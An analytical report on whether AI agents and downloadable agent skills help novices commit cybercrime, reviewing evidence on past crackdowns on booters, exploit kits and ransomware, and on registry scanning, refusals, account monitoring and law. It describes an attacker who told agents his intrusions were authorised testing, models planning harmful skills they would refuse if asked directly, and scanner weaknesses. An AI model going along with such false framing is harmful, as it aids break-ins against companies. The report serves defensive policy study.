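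That matters for the study's one statement about skills, that they were "heavily in demand" and that forum members were both requesting and advertising them. Hughes and colleagues give no count or prices and don't say what the skills were for, so some may have been for writing advertisements or building websites. Demand on these forums is also a poor guide to usefulness. Many people had asked for free access to WormGPT, but few seem to have benefited from it. Written guides also sold well on the anonymous markets of the 2010s, and nobody knows whether they worked.

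Even so, the demand for skills is a reason to think the forums may change. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had been changing what people could do, they would have seen a trade in tools, adaptations and services built around it. Up to the end of 2025 they saw very little of this, and members rarely shared even prompting advice, except on getting past safeguards. A trade in skills could be the start of such a market, or it could be another fad.

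Hughes and colleagues suggest that AI could also increase cybercrime without lowering the barrier to it. Forum members were worried about losing programming work to AI, and the researchers think unemployed developers, who already have the skills, may turn to fraud and hacking.

### How both can be true

Anthropic and OALABS describe people who got a lot out of AI, while the Cambridge archive contains many who got little. Both accounts are probably accurate, because they cover different groups. Anthropic sees only people who use its models, and it investigates those whose activity looks serious. The archive covers only what people post on open forums, so it misses invitation-only groups, private chats and people who work alone. People with a profitable method also have good reason not to share it.

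A hypothetical example shows how much the two views could differ. Suppose 20,000 people with little skill try to attack companies with an AI agent, and one in 200 succeeds. If each of these 100 new attackers breaks into 14 companies, there are 1,400 victims. Suppose also that all 20,000 post about their experience, and that researchers read 575 of the posts at random. They would find about three successes and more than 570 failures, and would rightly report that novices usually fail. An AI company that investigated the most harmful accounts would mostly see the 100 who succeeded. Neither would know the success rate among everyone who tried, which the question about the barrier depends on.

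The two groups also had different goals. The man in the OALABS case wanted to break into companies. An agent adapts to whatever a particular company has left exposed, which a ready-made script does not, so it offered him much more than it would offer a forum member who runs fake social media accounts. Few forum members seem to have attempted what he did.

Professional criminals may be getting results with AI beyond anything forum members have described. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that prominent criminals had planned a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw, which they had probably found and exploited with AI. Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which included an invented severity rating. The flaw let an intruder skip the second step of a login, so the criminals still needed valid passwords. Google may have stopped the attack before it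 began. The case still fits the forum researchers' view that AI mostly helps people who already know what they are doing.

Commercial interests may bias the company reports. Hughes and colleagues point out that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon, and that they and the AI companies rarely publish the data behind their reports. This is less of a concern for OALABS's account, which rests on the attacker's own logs. The direction of any bias in Anthropic's reports is hard to guess, because the company has reasons both to advertise its vigilance and to play down the harm its models do.

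AI agents have probably let some people attack companies that they could not have attacked before, but these people are probably a small minority of the novices who try. The evidence that agent skills are responsible is much weaker. No published case shows a novice who succeeded because of a downloaded hacking skill, and the unskilled man whose attacks are best documented apparently succeeded without one.

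Companies that run hosted models could find out more, because the text of a skill normally passes through their systems when an agent loads it. A company could count the banned accounts that had loaded a public hacking skill, then compare how far their owners got with how far similar users got without one. The comparison would need some care, since skilled attackers might be more likely to choose good skills, but it would be better evidence than another striking case.

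## What reduced the earlier trades in attack tools?

Police, payment companies and software makers all tried to shrink the earlier trades in attack tools, and several succeeded for a while. The best evidence concerns booters, the cheap attack-for-hire sites, because researchers had counted booter attacks weekly for years before police acted. Seizing many booter sites at once cut attacks by up to about 40% for six to ten weeks. Some other measures may have had longer-lasting benefits, but the evidence for them is much weaker.

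The table ranks the measures by the strength of the evidence, which is not the same as the size of the effect.

| Measure | Evidence | How long the effect lasted | Where offenders went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing many booter sites at once | Time-series studies with several independent counts of attacks | 6 to 10 weeks | Other booters, new web addresses, other kinds of attack |
| Adverts warning would-be booter customers | Time series with a comparison country, but mixed results in later campaigns | About seven months | Perhaps nowhere, if they never started |
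| Cutting off payments | Researchers' monitoring of sellers before and after | Weeks for booters, months for counterfeit software | Other banks, Bitcoin |
| Closing marketplaces | Studies of drug sales, not of attack tools | About two months | Other markets |
| Discrediting the LockBit ransomware group | Police figures from seized records, company estimates of ransoms | Unclear | Probably other groups |
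| Arresting the people behind exploit kits | Security companies' traffic counts | Permanent for the kit, not for the trade | Rival kits |
| Automatic updates and the end of Flash | Timing and a plausible mechanism | Apparently permanent | Other ways of infecting computers |
| Acting against unlicensed Cobalt Strike | Claims by police and the product's owner | Two years, according to the owner | Probably similar tools |
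| Operation Endgame | Police counts of what they seized | Unknown | Unknown |

### Seizing booter sites

In *Booting the Booters*, Collier and colleagues used records from their decoy computers to model the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019. Their model predicts each week's number from the long-term trend and the time of year, since attacks rise in school holidays, and estimates how far the real number fell below the prediction after a particular event. The coefficient for the December 2018 seizures is −0.393 on a logarithmic scale, which means that attacks ran at e to the power of −0.393, or 0.675 times the predicted level, a fall of about 32%.

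| Event | Date | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its booter section | October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| British court sentences a man over vDOS, a large booter | December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, then the biggest booter | April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| US court sentences an author of the Mirai malware | October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
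| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and arrests three operators | December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

The longest reduction lasted 13 weeks. It followed the closure of the section of Hack Forums where booters advertised and customers compared them, which made a working booter harder to find. The site's owner closed the section after a phone call from an FBI agent. The closure may not explain the whole reduction, because police in 13 countries also arrested 34 people in a joint action against booter users during those 13 weeks.

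The sentencings are harder to interpret because other police actions took place around the time of the Mirai sentencing, and several other court cases had no visible effect. Collier and colleagues conclude that publicity about sentences does not consistently reduce attacks.

The researchers looked for unusual drops in attacks and then matched them to events in the news, so with about a dozen events to choose from, some matches could be luck. The differences between countries make this less likely. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell in the United States and Germany but not significantly in Russia. Attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, rose by 146%, presumably in revenge.

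When the December 2018 operation closed two of the three leading booters, their customers moved elsewhere, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. Growth resumed the following March, when one of the seized booters came back under a similar name. Collier and colleagues think that some of the trade switched to networks of infected computers, which their decoys can't detect, so the decoy data probably overstate the lasting effect. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), which used traffic records from a major internet exchange and two internet providers, also found only a temporary reduction after the operation.

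Four years later, police tried again on a larger scale. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time, and it seized another 13 domains in May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect using four separate counts of attacks. The estimated falls in the table account for the season and the long-term trend. These estimates and their 95% confidence intervals are converted from the paper's model coefficients.

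| Who counted | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Estimated fall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge decoys | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% | 3% to 62% |
| AmpPot, another network of decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% | 13% to 63% |
| The security company NETSCOUT (only the type of attack that booters favour) | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% | 4% to 26% |
| The booters themselves | 55 million | 45 million | 13% | 5% to 20% |

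All four counts fell, then recovered within about six weeks. This measure ranks first mainly because these independent sources agree. The size of the effect is much less certain, as the intervals show. Attacks often drop around Christmas, and two of the four counts fell significantly at Christmas 2021, when there had been no seizures. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as an upper bound.

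The May 2023 seizures had no significant effect on any of the counts. They took down 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 came back, half within 42 hours. After the first wave, 25 of the 48 booters had returned, half of those within 19 hours. Operators had learned to set up a new web address quickly, and fewer of them registered their domains through American companies.

The sites that came back after the seizures got 80% to 90% fewer visits at their new addresses. But the number of attacks recovered, so the customers, or new ones, must have found other suppliers. Two major booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves, and smaller new ones appeared. The operators of two of the 23 sites that never returned said openly that they were giving up, and advertised domains and source code for sale or looked for freelance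 work. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may remove only the least committed operators.

Only about 2% of visits to the seized addresses came through a public proxy, a simple way of hiding one's location, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. Vu and colleagues take this as a sign that the users were fairly unskilled. About three-quarters of the visitors tried only one of the seized sites. Some visitors may have given up, but nobody can tell how many went straight to a booter that was still working.

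### Warning the customers

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters. The adverts told them that these attacks were illegal. According to Vu and colleagues, the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on the UK with attacks on the US, where nobody saw the adverts. They set both countries' attack counts to 100 in June 2016 and measured how steeply each rose.

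| Period | UK trend | US trend |
|---|---|---|
| January to December 2017 | +3.2 | +5.3 |
| While the adverts ran | −0.1 | +6.8 |

If the UK's trend had steepened as much as the American one, it would have risen from 3.2 to about 4.7, but growth stopped instead. Attacks on the UK began to grow again a few months after the adverts ended. The comparison assumes that people mostly attack targets in their own country, which is plausible for gamers but not certain. The campaign also began within days of the British vDOS sentencing, and police arrested alleged Webstresser administrators in the UK and elsewhere while it was running. Those events had short effects in most places, so they probably don't explain a change that lasted more than half a year.

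Later campaigns had less impressive results. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) compared changes across countries to evaluate seven campaigns that European police ran in 2021 and 2022. Vu and colleagues describe the results as mixed and short-term. Together with the British campaign, these seven are still better evidence than exists for most of the other measures, but they don't justify much confidence that the British result would repeat.

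Collier and colleagues think the British adverts worked on new users rather than existing ones. Many people in the booter scene believed that using the services was legal, or close to it, and a beginner who learns otherwise may not start. Someone who has never used a booter also has no supplier to replace. Deterring beginners is a good way to intervene because the trade depends on a steady supply of them.

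In December 2022 the agency set up fake booters, which let visitors register and then displayed a warning. They attracted 7,001 visits in two months, but most of the interest faded after about a week. People on Hack Forums warned each other about the fake sites. Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest on the forum than researchers had found five years earlier, when members mostly doubted that the British police were competent. Any of the police's actions, or all of them together, could have caused that change.

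### Cutting off payments

Booters of the early 2010s took most of their money through PayPal. In 2014, Karami and colleagues monitored 60 booters for about six weeks, then began reporting the PayPal accounts they found. PayPal froze those it confirmed were breaking its rules. The results below cover the 23 booters that could use PayPal for at least half of those six weeks.

| | Before | During the action |
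|---|---|---|
| Average life of a PayPal account | 7.8 days | 3.1 days |
| Share of booters working and able to take PayPal | 70% to 80% | 10% to 30% after a few weeks |
| Share of time PayPal was unavailable | 20% | 63% |

Seven of the 23 booters shut down, and some operators publicly blamed losing money in frozen accounts. Most of the others added Bitcoin or another payment method. Some hid their addresses from PayPal or asked customers to request payment details by hand. The study has no comparison group, and booters often closed for other reasons, so PayPal's action may not have caused all seven closures. Karami and colleagues measured the sites' ability to take payments, not the number of attacks.

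Collier and colleagues cite a later study of vDOS, the large booter, which found that only 11% of customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin when PayPal was no longer available. Buying Bitcoin was not very difficult even then, so a small inconvenience seems to have put off about nine in ten of these customers, at least from that site. Some may have gone to a booter that still accepted PayPal. Losing most of its old customers didn't close vDOS, which probably remained profitable until its operators were arrested.

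Payment companies had already done more damage to a related trade, the sale of counterfeit medicines and pirated software. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, studied 40 programmes that sold these goods, mostly through spam. Like ransomware groups, the programmes used affiliates, who earned a commission for finding customers. A programme could replace a seized web address in minutes for a few dollars, but it needed a bank willing to process card payments. Few banks would, and those that did often held back 10% of the revenue for three to six months in case of complaints. Losing a bank could therefore cost a programme hundreds of thousands of dollars and weeks of work.

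McCoy and colleagues placed test orders for about two years to see which bank handled each payment. Meanwhile, owners of the counterfeited brands complained to the card networks about some of the accounts that received the payments. The table shows what happened to the next test order after an account stopped working.

| Next order | 185 accounts without complaints | 48 accounts with complaints |
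|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Failed, as did all later orders | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly forced programmes to change banks. They hardly raised the overall rate of permanent order failure, but the two trades differed. For pirated software, 6 of the 16 accounts with complaints (38%) were followed by permanent order failure, compared with 18% of those without. For medicines, the rate was slightly lower with complaints than without. The numbers are small, and the brand owners didn't choose which accounts to complain about at random.

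McCoy and colleagues think persistence made the difference. One large software company targeted every programme selling pirated software and complained about each new account immediately, so no bank had a reason to take these customers. One seller wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM was the trade's name for pirated software). It also helped that a Latvian bank that handled much of the trade happened to get caught up in a banking crisis in the same month. The medicine sellers had more money, more banks and less persistent opponents. Some of them began phoning new customers before charging their cards, to screen out investigators making test purchases.

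This is good evidence that payments were a weak point for sellers who took credit cards from the public. Ransomware groups don't take credit cards, and booters now rely largely on cryptocurrency.

### Closing marketplaces

In April 2023 police seized Genesis Market, which sold stolen logins and browser data, and arrested 119 people in 17 countries. There seems to be no study of how much account fraud fell afterwards. Police found 27 million stolen logins in a single operation in June 2026, so the trade continued.

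Better evidence comes from the anonymous markets that sell drugs, some of which also sold the malware and stolen card details that van Wegberg and colleagues counted. In 2014 police closed several of these markets in Operation Onymous. A study that Collier and colleagues summarise found that the number of active dealers fell for about two months and drug purchases fell by less, with no visible long-term effect. Another study found that these markets earned more after courts imposed heavy sentences, perhaps because more people learned of the markets from the publicity. These results may not apply to attack tools, since drug users need a supplier more regularly than malware buyers do.

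Police have also taken advantage of users moving between markets. When they closed AlphaBay, the largest of these markets, in 2017, many of its users moved to a rival called Hansa. Dutch police were already secretly running Hansa and used it to collect information about the new arrivals.

### Discrediting LockBit

In Operation Cronos, a British-led action against LockBit in February 2024, police seized servers, took over the group's leak site and used it to publish information about the group. In May they named Khoroshev as its leader. Police showed that LockBit had not reliably protected its affiliates' identities or deleted files when victims paid, though affiliates had trusted it to do both.

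Vu and colleagues note that LockBit was back online within a week of the National Crime Agency's operation, but by the agency's count the group lost almost two-thirds of its affiliates. The agency had LockBit's own records for the number before the operation, but it was judging its own success. Affiliates who left LockBit could also work for another group.

Total ransom payments would be a better measure because they include payments to affiliates who moved. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024, a fall of 35%. It later identified more payments and raised the 2024 figure to about $892 million, which reduces the fall to 29%. Its 2025 estimate of about $820 million may also rise.

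Operation Cronos probably explains only part of the fall in 2024. Prosecutors say LockBit has taken at least $500 million since 2019, an average of roughly $110 million a year. Losing all of that would explain less than a third of a fall of about $360 million, though LockBit's share may have been larger by 2023 and the operation may have frightened other groups too. Another leading group, ALPHV, also collapsed in March 2024, apparently after its leaders kept a $22 million ransom that they owed partly to an affiliate. More victims were also refusing to pay, in part because companies had better backups.

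These explanations are hard to separate with only one total per year. Payments also don't measure the number of attacks. Groups claimed a record number of victims in the third quarter of 2026, more than two years after the operation. LockBit shrank a great deal, and ransomware as a whole probably became less profitable, but the number of attacks does not seem to have fallen for long.

### Arresting the people behind exploit kits

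Russian police arrested the author of the Blackhole exploit kit in October 2013, and without his updates the kit soon became useless. In 2016, SecurityWeek quoted F-Secure's Sean Sullivan, who attributed Blackhole's end to law enforcement. The trade in exploit kits continued after the arrest, and by early 2016 Angler had about two-thirds of all exploit kit traffic, according to SecurityWeek.

Angler itself disappeared that June. Russian police had just arrested about 50 people over Lurk, malware used for financial theft, and Biasini, a researcher at Cisco Talos, said Angler was gone within a week. He had estimated that Angler's users made about $60 million a year from ransomware alone. The arrests looked like the most effective in the history of these trades, though at first nobody was sure they were why Angler had disappeared. Proofpoint's *Is Angler EK Sleeping with the Fishes?* called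 the link speculation, and Angler had already vanished for several weeks at the start of the year and come back.

The link became more convincing in August, when a researcher who had investigated Lurk told The Register (2016) that Lurk and Angler shared much of their infrastructure. He thought that Lurk's owners rented out Angler as a side business. The timing still fits poorly, because Angler traffic had been falling sharply since mid-May, before the arrests became public, and many users had already moved to a rival called Neutrino, according to Security Affairs' *Exploit kit traffic drops by 96% since April, what is happening?* The operators may have noticed the investigation or been leaving anyway.

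Angler's end can't explain the whole decline either. Proofpoint measured a 96% fall in exploit kit traffic from the start of April. If Angler had two-thirds of the traffic, its disappearance would have cut the total by about 67%, so traffic from the other kits must also have fallen by almost 90%. Another large kit, Nuclear, disappeared around the same time, for reasons that seem to have been unclear.

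The monthly price of the Neutrino kit doubled from $3,500 to $7,000, and weekly rentals ended (Loeb, 2016). Beginners could no longer rent a leading kit for a few hundred dollars, as they could in Blackhole's day, so the arrests may have raised the barrier for newcomers more than they hindered established gangs. It is unclear how long the higher price lasted.

### Removing the weakness

Exploit kits never regained the position they had in early 2016, and a lack of computers left to infect explains this better than arrests do. Kits relied on old flaws, and therefore on people who put off installing updates. Arrests are an unlikely explanation because a new kit had quickly replaced Blackhole.

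Browser makers gradually stopped leaving it to users to install updates. Chrome has updated itself since its release in 2008, and other browsers followed. Browsers also began to block Flash, one of the main targets of exploit kits, unless the user chose to run it, and Adobe stopped supporting it at the end of 2020.

Browser updates could have ruined the business by making each infection much more expensive. In 2012 a renter paid about three cents at most in traffic for each infected computer. If updates reduced the infection rate from 10% to 0.5% (an invented figure), the traffic for each infection would cost up to about 60 cents, and the kit rental for each infection would also cost twenty times as much. Switching suppliers would not have solved this, because every kit targeted the same browsers.

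The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. The change happened everywhere over the same several years, so there is no comparison group and no clear date for a before-and-after count. Ransomware gangs were also discovering that one company could pay more than thousands of home users, and they could reach companies through e-mail attachments or stolen passwords. This probably drew some criminals away from kits, regardless of the changes to browsers. The explanation still deserves more weight than its place in the ranking suggests because, unlike arrests, it accounts for why nobody successfully rebuilt the trade.

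### Unlicensed copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a legitimate product for security testers, so its owner, Fortra, went after the pirated copies that criminals use, since closing the supplier was not an option. In March 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and a health-sector security organisation obtained a US court order that let them take down servers running these copies. In June 2024 the National Crime Agency led an operation that reported 690 internet addresses to the companies hosting them, and 593 were offline by the end of the week.

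In 2025 Fortra said that the number of unlicensed copies it saw in use had fallen by 80% in two years. That would be a larger and longer effect than any of the booter operations had. But Fortra's count has not been independently checked, and it would also have fallen if criminals hid their servers better. Some criminals probably moved to similar tools, including free ones, so the number of attacks may have changed little or not at all.

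### Operation Endgame

The largest current campaign is Operation Endgame, which Europol, the European Union's police agency, has coordinated since 2024. Its targets include password-stealing malware and loaders, which get into a computer and install other malware for paying customers. These tools do some of the work that exploit kits used to do, and ransomware gangs rely on them to get into companies.

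In the round that Europol announced on 24 June 2026, police acted against SocGholish, Amadey and StealC, which *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes as major malware platforms for hire. Police took hundreds of servers offline and froze €41 million in cryptocurrency, according to *Opération Endgame* (Baba Aissa, 2026).

The next round, in November, hit Gootloader, CastleRAT and, again, StealC. Police seized 235 servers (Zorz, 2026, *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins*), and the operation exposed 6.4 million stolen logins (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). Gootloader's operators had broken into ordinary websites and pushed them up the search results to attract victims. Police also seized 218 domain names and cleaned 681 websites,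 according to the Dutch police's announcement, *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026).

Police took a lot, but these numbers don't measure how much that limited what criminals could do. Servers are cheap to replace, as the booter operators showed. Stolen logins stop being useful once their owners change their passwords, but the announcements don't include how many did. StealC appeared in both rounds, less than five months apart, which suggests that the June action did not shut it down completely, although police may have deliberately left part of the network for later.

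The number of ransomware victims would be a more useful measure, but claimed attacks reached a record in the quarter after the June round. Gangs may have been using access they had bought earlier, and there might have been even more attacks without Operation Endgame. Vu and colleagues could estimate what would have happened without the booter seizures because they had years of weekly counts from several sources. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for Operation Endgame.

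## Which of those measures can reach agent skills?

Police could shut down booters because each one depended on a server, a web address and an operator who kept it running. A published skill depends on none of these, since anybody can copy the folder, usually for free, and the copy still works if the author goes to prison. A skill needs a model to run it, so AI companies have more to act on than the police do. Registries can make harmful skills harder to find. Neither AI companies nor registries can do much about a copy on someone's own computer that runs on an open-weight model.

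| Earlier measure | What it acted on | Closest equivalent for skills | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing booter sites | Servers and addresses that customers needed for every attack | Removing skills from registries | Registries removed all 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues reported, and "some" of the harmful ones that Jiang and colleagues reported |
| Closing marketplaces | Places where strangers met to trade | Closing a registry | None, and many skills would remain on GitHub |
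| Arresting exploit kit authors | People who kept the kits up to date | Prosecuting skill authors | No known case |
| Cutting off payments | PayPal accounts and banks | Closing offenders' accounts with AI companies | Anthropic banned at least 832 accounts in a year, with unknown effect on attacks |
| Warning would-be booter customers | Beginners who thought the attacks were legal | A warning when someone searches for or loads a hacking skill | None |
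| Discrediting the LockBit ransomware group | Affiliates' trust in the group | Publicising skills that rob the people who install them | Many such skills exist, but nobody has measured whether they put offenders off |
| Acting against unlicensed Cobalt Strike | Servers running pirated copies of a tool for security testers | Giving a model's full hacking help only to verified testers | Too little to judge |
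| Automatic software updates | Flaws in victims' computers | The same updates | None specific to skills |

Software updates protect even against an attacker who runs a private copy of a skill on an open-weight model. An agent following a hacking skill still needs a flaw or a stolen password, and an update removes the flaw for every attacker. Updates don't help against skills for fraud, because fraud exploits people.

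### What registries look for

Registries mostly check whether a skill endangers the person who installs it, and the security guidance they can draw on has the same focus. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, covers hidden malware, excessive permissions and poor isolation, among others, in its *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026). None of the ten headings concerns a skill that openly offers to help with a crime. Scanning for malicious code also protects the installer. Novaknown, a small technology site, reports in *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) that Anthropic began scanning add-ons this way in August, for Enterprise customers only.

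Jiang and colleagues note that ClawHub's scans check for known malware, malicious links and hidden instructions, but not for breaches of AI companies' usage policies. The way researchers test scanners may even discourage checks for such breaches. When a scanner blocked a skill for its harmful content, Yang and colleagues counted the block as a false positive, which was reasonable because they were testing for attacks on the user. But a registry that tuned its scanners to this standard would get no better at stopping skills that help users commit fraud.

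It isn't always clear whether a registry scans its skills. Jiang and colleagues report that Skills.Rest describes automated scans and manual review of submissions, but Yang and colleagues list both Skills.Rest and SkillsMP as having no scanner.

The scanners are also unreliable at finding hidden attacks. ClawHub's own rule-based engine caught 66 of the 886 malicious skills that Yang and colleagues gave it (7.4%), without blocking any harmless ones. ClawHub also runs scanners from NVIDIA and Tencent, which did much better but had more false alarms. The best scanner in the test, which no registry uses, caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly blocked 6.3% of the harmless ones. If it did equally well on the 66,157 ClawHub skills where Zhao and colleagues found 627 malicious ones, it would catch about 583 of them and wrongly block about 4,100 harmless skills. About seven in every eight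 blocked skills would then be harmless.

Registries that don't want to lose thousands of harmless skills have to settle for warnings, which can become so common that they mean little. NVIDIA's scanner recommends against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills Yang and colleagues checked. Xiong and Zhang compared the scan results displayed on ClawHub with the judgement of two human reviewers. Depending on the scanner, the results flagged 22% to 61% of the skills the reviewers thought needed a closer look. These rates are rough because they come from a pool of only 276 skills.

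Scanning for harmful purpose would raise another difficulty. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by staff of NVIDIA and the foundation behind ClawHub, argues that whether a skill is acceptable depends on its code, its stated purpose, the access it requests and where someone uses it. This is a good reason not to let a scanner decide about a hacking skill, because a licensed tester and an intruder can use the same file. It is a weaker reason for fraud skills, where the stated purpose is often enough to decide.

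A registry could use a scanner to choose which skills a person should read. Jiang and colleagues' method flagged 4,858 skills across two registries, about a quarter of them wrongly. At ten minutes each, one reviewer could read them all in about 810 hours, or 20 working weeks. That is manageable, although new skills arrive all the time and some authors would learn to write blander descriptions to avoid being flagged.

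### What registries removed

By the time Liu and colleagues submitted their paper, 147 of the 157 malicious skills they had reported (93.6%) had been removed, and the other ten were removed later. ClawHub also seems to have removed nearly all of those that Zhao and colleagues found.

Jiang and colleagues reported harmful skills to the registries too, but say only that the registries removed "some" of them. Xiong and Zhang's counts suggest that there was no mass removal of harmful skills from ClawHub in early summer. Of the 65,175 skills listed there on 22 June, 63,574 were still up on 14 July. The other 1,601 include any that their authors withdrew. If 8.8% of the June listings were harmful, as in March, ClawHub had about 5,800 harmful skills. Even if every listing that disappeared was harmful, about 4,200 would have remained.

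Registries probably find malicious skills easier to deal with than harmful ones, partly because a few accounts post most of the malicious skills, whereas banning one account usually removes only a few harmful ones. A person whose passwords a skill has stolen may also report it, but a person who wanted a hacking skill and got one won't, and the victim of the hacking will probably never see the listing.

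Removing a listing also doesn't delete the skill. Skills.Rest and SkillsMP mostly index folders that authors keep on GitHub, and anyone who has downloaded a skill still has it. Removal mainly makes skills harder for newcomers to find. That may still help, since booter attacks fell for a while after Hack Forums closed its booter section.

### Rules against harmful skills

ClawHub's written rules cover much more than its scans do. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage*, as of around June 2026, bars skills for account takeover, scams, covert monitoring and evading bans, and generally any skill whose main purpose is abuse. It allows defensive security work that is "framed for authorized review" and leaves decisions to people. So ClawHub already prohibits much of what Jiang and colleagues found there.

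An apparently earlier version of OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* gave more detailed examples and told reviewers to "bias toward action" when a skill was clearly built for evasion or deception. The later version leaves out that advice and adds rules against mass-publishing near-identical skills and faking downloads, which might make ClawHub's download counts somewhat more trustworthy.

According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, any signed-in user can report a skill for breaking the usage rules. Staff can then hide or remove it and ban the publisher, who can appeal. OpenClaw doesn't seem to have published how often it has hidden or removed a skill for hacking or fraud. Pandey and colleagues still found openly offensive tools on ClawHub and SkillsMP in July and August, though the rules may allow many of them.

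### Refusals, monitoring and bans

AI companies had rules against misuse before agent skills existed. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025) announced a section prohibiting malicious attacks on computers and networks, in force from 15 September 2025, a month before the company released agent skills. Applying such rules when the instructions come from a skill is harder than writing them.

In Jiang and colleagues' tests, refusals depended most on whether the user stated a harmful aim. The table shows how often six models refused in the 130 cases of prohibited use.

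| What the model received | Average refusals | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful request without a skill | 91% | 100% |
| The same request with a harmful skill | 65% | 99% |
| A harmful skill and a request to plan how to carry out its purpose | 15% | 51% |

In half of the 780 pairings of a model and a skill, the model made the plan when the user stated no aim but refused when the user stated one. The reverse happened in only one pairing. The models could therefore recognise the harm, but they often didn't refuse on the basis of a skill's text alone. Training on skill text could probably close much of this gap, since GPT-5.4 Mini refused far more often than the others, though it still made plans for about half of the harmful skills. Nobody seems to have published the same test on the strongest models of late 2026.

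Refusals work less well against a person who lies. The man who used AI agents to break into 14 companies told the agents it was authorised testing, and they rarely objected. A model can't check such a claim, but the company that runs the model can look at what the user's account does over weeks.

Public skills could make this monitoring easier. Everyone who downloads the same skill gives the agent the same text, which normally passes through the company's systems, so the company could keep copies of known hacking skills and detect when an account loads one. A match would not prove misuse, because testers load these skills too, but it would suggest which accounts to examine. An attacker could avoid a match by having another model reword the skill first, though novices who depend on ready-made packages are probably the least likely to think of that.

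Anthropic and Google both ban accounts, but neither has published what the account owners did next. Many could have opened a new account, bought a stolen one or switched to another company's model. The man with the 14 victims was using a software developer's Claude installation, so a ban would have affected the developer. Bans still slow offenders down, and a company that runs the model can collect evidence to use in court, as Microsoft did against the network it calls Storm-2139.

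### Verified access

Some developers have begun to let verified security professionals use their models for tasks the models would refuse for other customers. OpenAI introduced such a scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Customers prove who they are and what work they do, so the company no longer has to rely on the conversation alone to tell whether someone who claims to be a tester is telling the truth. It can also make the model stricter with everyone else.

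There seems to be no published estimate of how much such schemes reduce misuse. Cobalt Strike is a discouraging precedent, because criminals used pirated copies. A thief could likewise take over a verified tester's account, but the developer of a hosted model can close that account in minutes, whereas the maker of Cobalt Strike had to track down copies around the world.

Verification also burdens legitimate users. A large security firm can easily produce the paperwork, but a student, a hobbyist who reports flaws, or the only IT worker at a small charity may not be able to. If the checks are strict, those people get a less helpful model, and some will switch to one that doesn't require verification.

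### Open-weight models

Verified access, monitoring and bans work only when the user sends requests to the developer, which someone running an open-weight model on their own computer doesn't do.

Downloaded open-weight models include refusal training, and the three that Jiang and colleagues tested refused many of the prohibited requests that came with a skill. But people can download altered copies without this training, so improving it affects only those who use the model as released.

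Some control over open-weight models remains because the best ones need expensive computers, so many people rent access from a hosting company. That company could monitor and ban customers, as the developers of hosted models do. Sites that distribute models could also take down copies altered for misuse. Both measures are only partial, since hosts compete for customers and altered copies can reappear elsewhere.

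### The law on attack tools

The Budapest Convention of 2001 is the main international treaty on cybercrime. Under Article 6, members must make it a crime to produce, sell or distribute a "device, including a computer program" designed or adapted primarily for offences such as breaking into computers, if the person intends it to be used for such an offence. The article exempts authorised testing. The drafters considered covering only tools with no lawful use, but thought that would make prosecution almost impossible. Members may opt out of parts of the article, and the United States has done so for tools designed to damage data or disrupt systems.

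In the United Kingdom, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 creates three offences, with a maximum sentence of two years:

- making or supplying an article with the intention that someone use it in a computer offence;
- supplying an article in the belief that someone is likely to use it that way;
- obtaining an article in order to commit such an offence, or to pass it on for that purpose.

The Act defines an article as including "any program or data held in electronic form". A text file of instructions is data in electronic form, so a hacking skill seems to qualify even if it contains no scripts. It is less clear whether the treaty's wording covers such a skill. Plain-English instructions that an agent carries out work much like a program, but no court seems to have ruled on whether they count as one.

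A novice who downloads a hacking skill in order to break into a company's network has already committed the third offence, and attacking the company is a further offence. The skill author's liability depends on intent, which is hard to prove if the file contains a line about authorised testing. The second offence, however, doesn't require intent, and read literally it could cover honest publishers who know that some criminals will download their tools. Under their guidance, British prosecutors address this by considering, among other things, whether the tool is widely used for legitimate purposes.

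The law is harsher on fraud skills. Under the Fraud Act 2006, making or supplying an article for use in fraud carries up to ten years in prison, and "article" again includes electronic data.

Registries could in theory be liable too. The Budapest Convention's explanatory report counts compiling links to attack tools as making them available, and a registry does this when it indexes skills on GitHub. But the operator would also need criminal intent, and an automatic index of a million skills is poor evidence of that.

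American law gives published instructions more protection, within limits. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for that stage of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book, a concession few skill authors would make.

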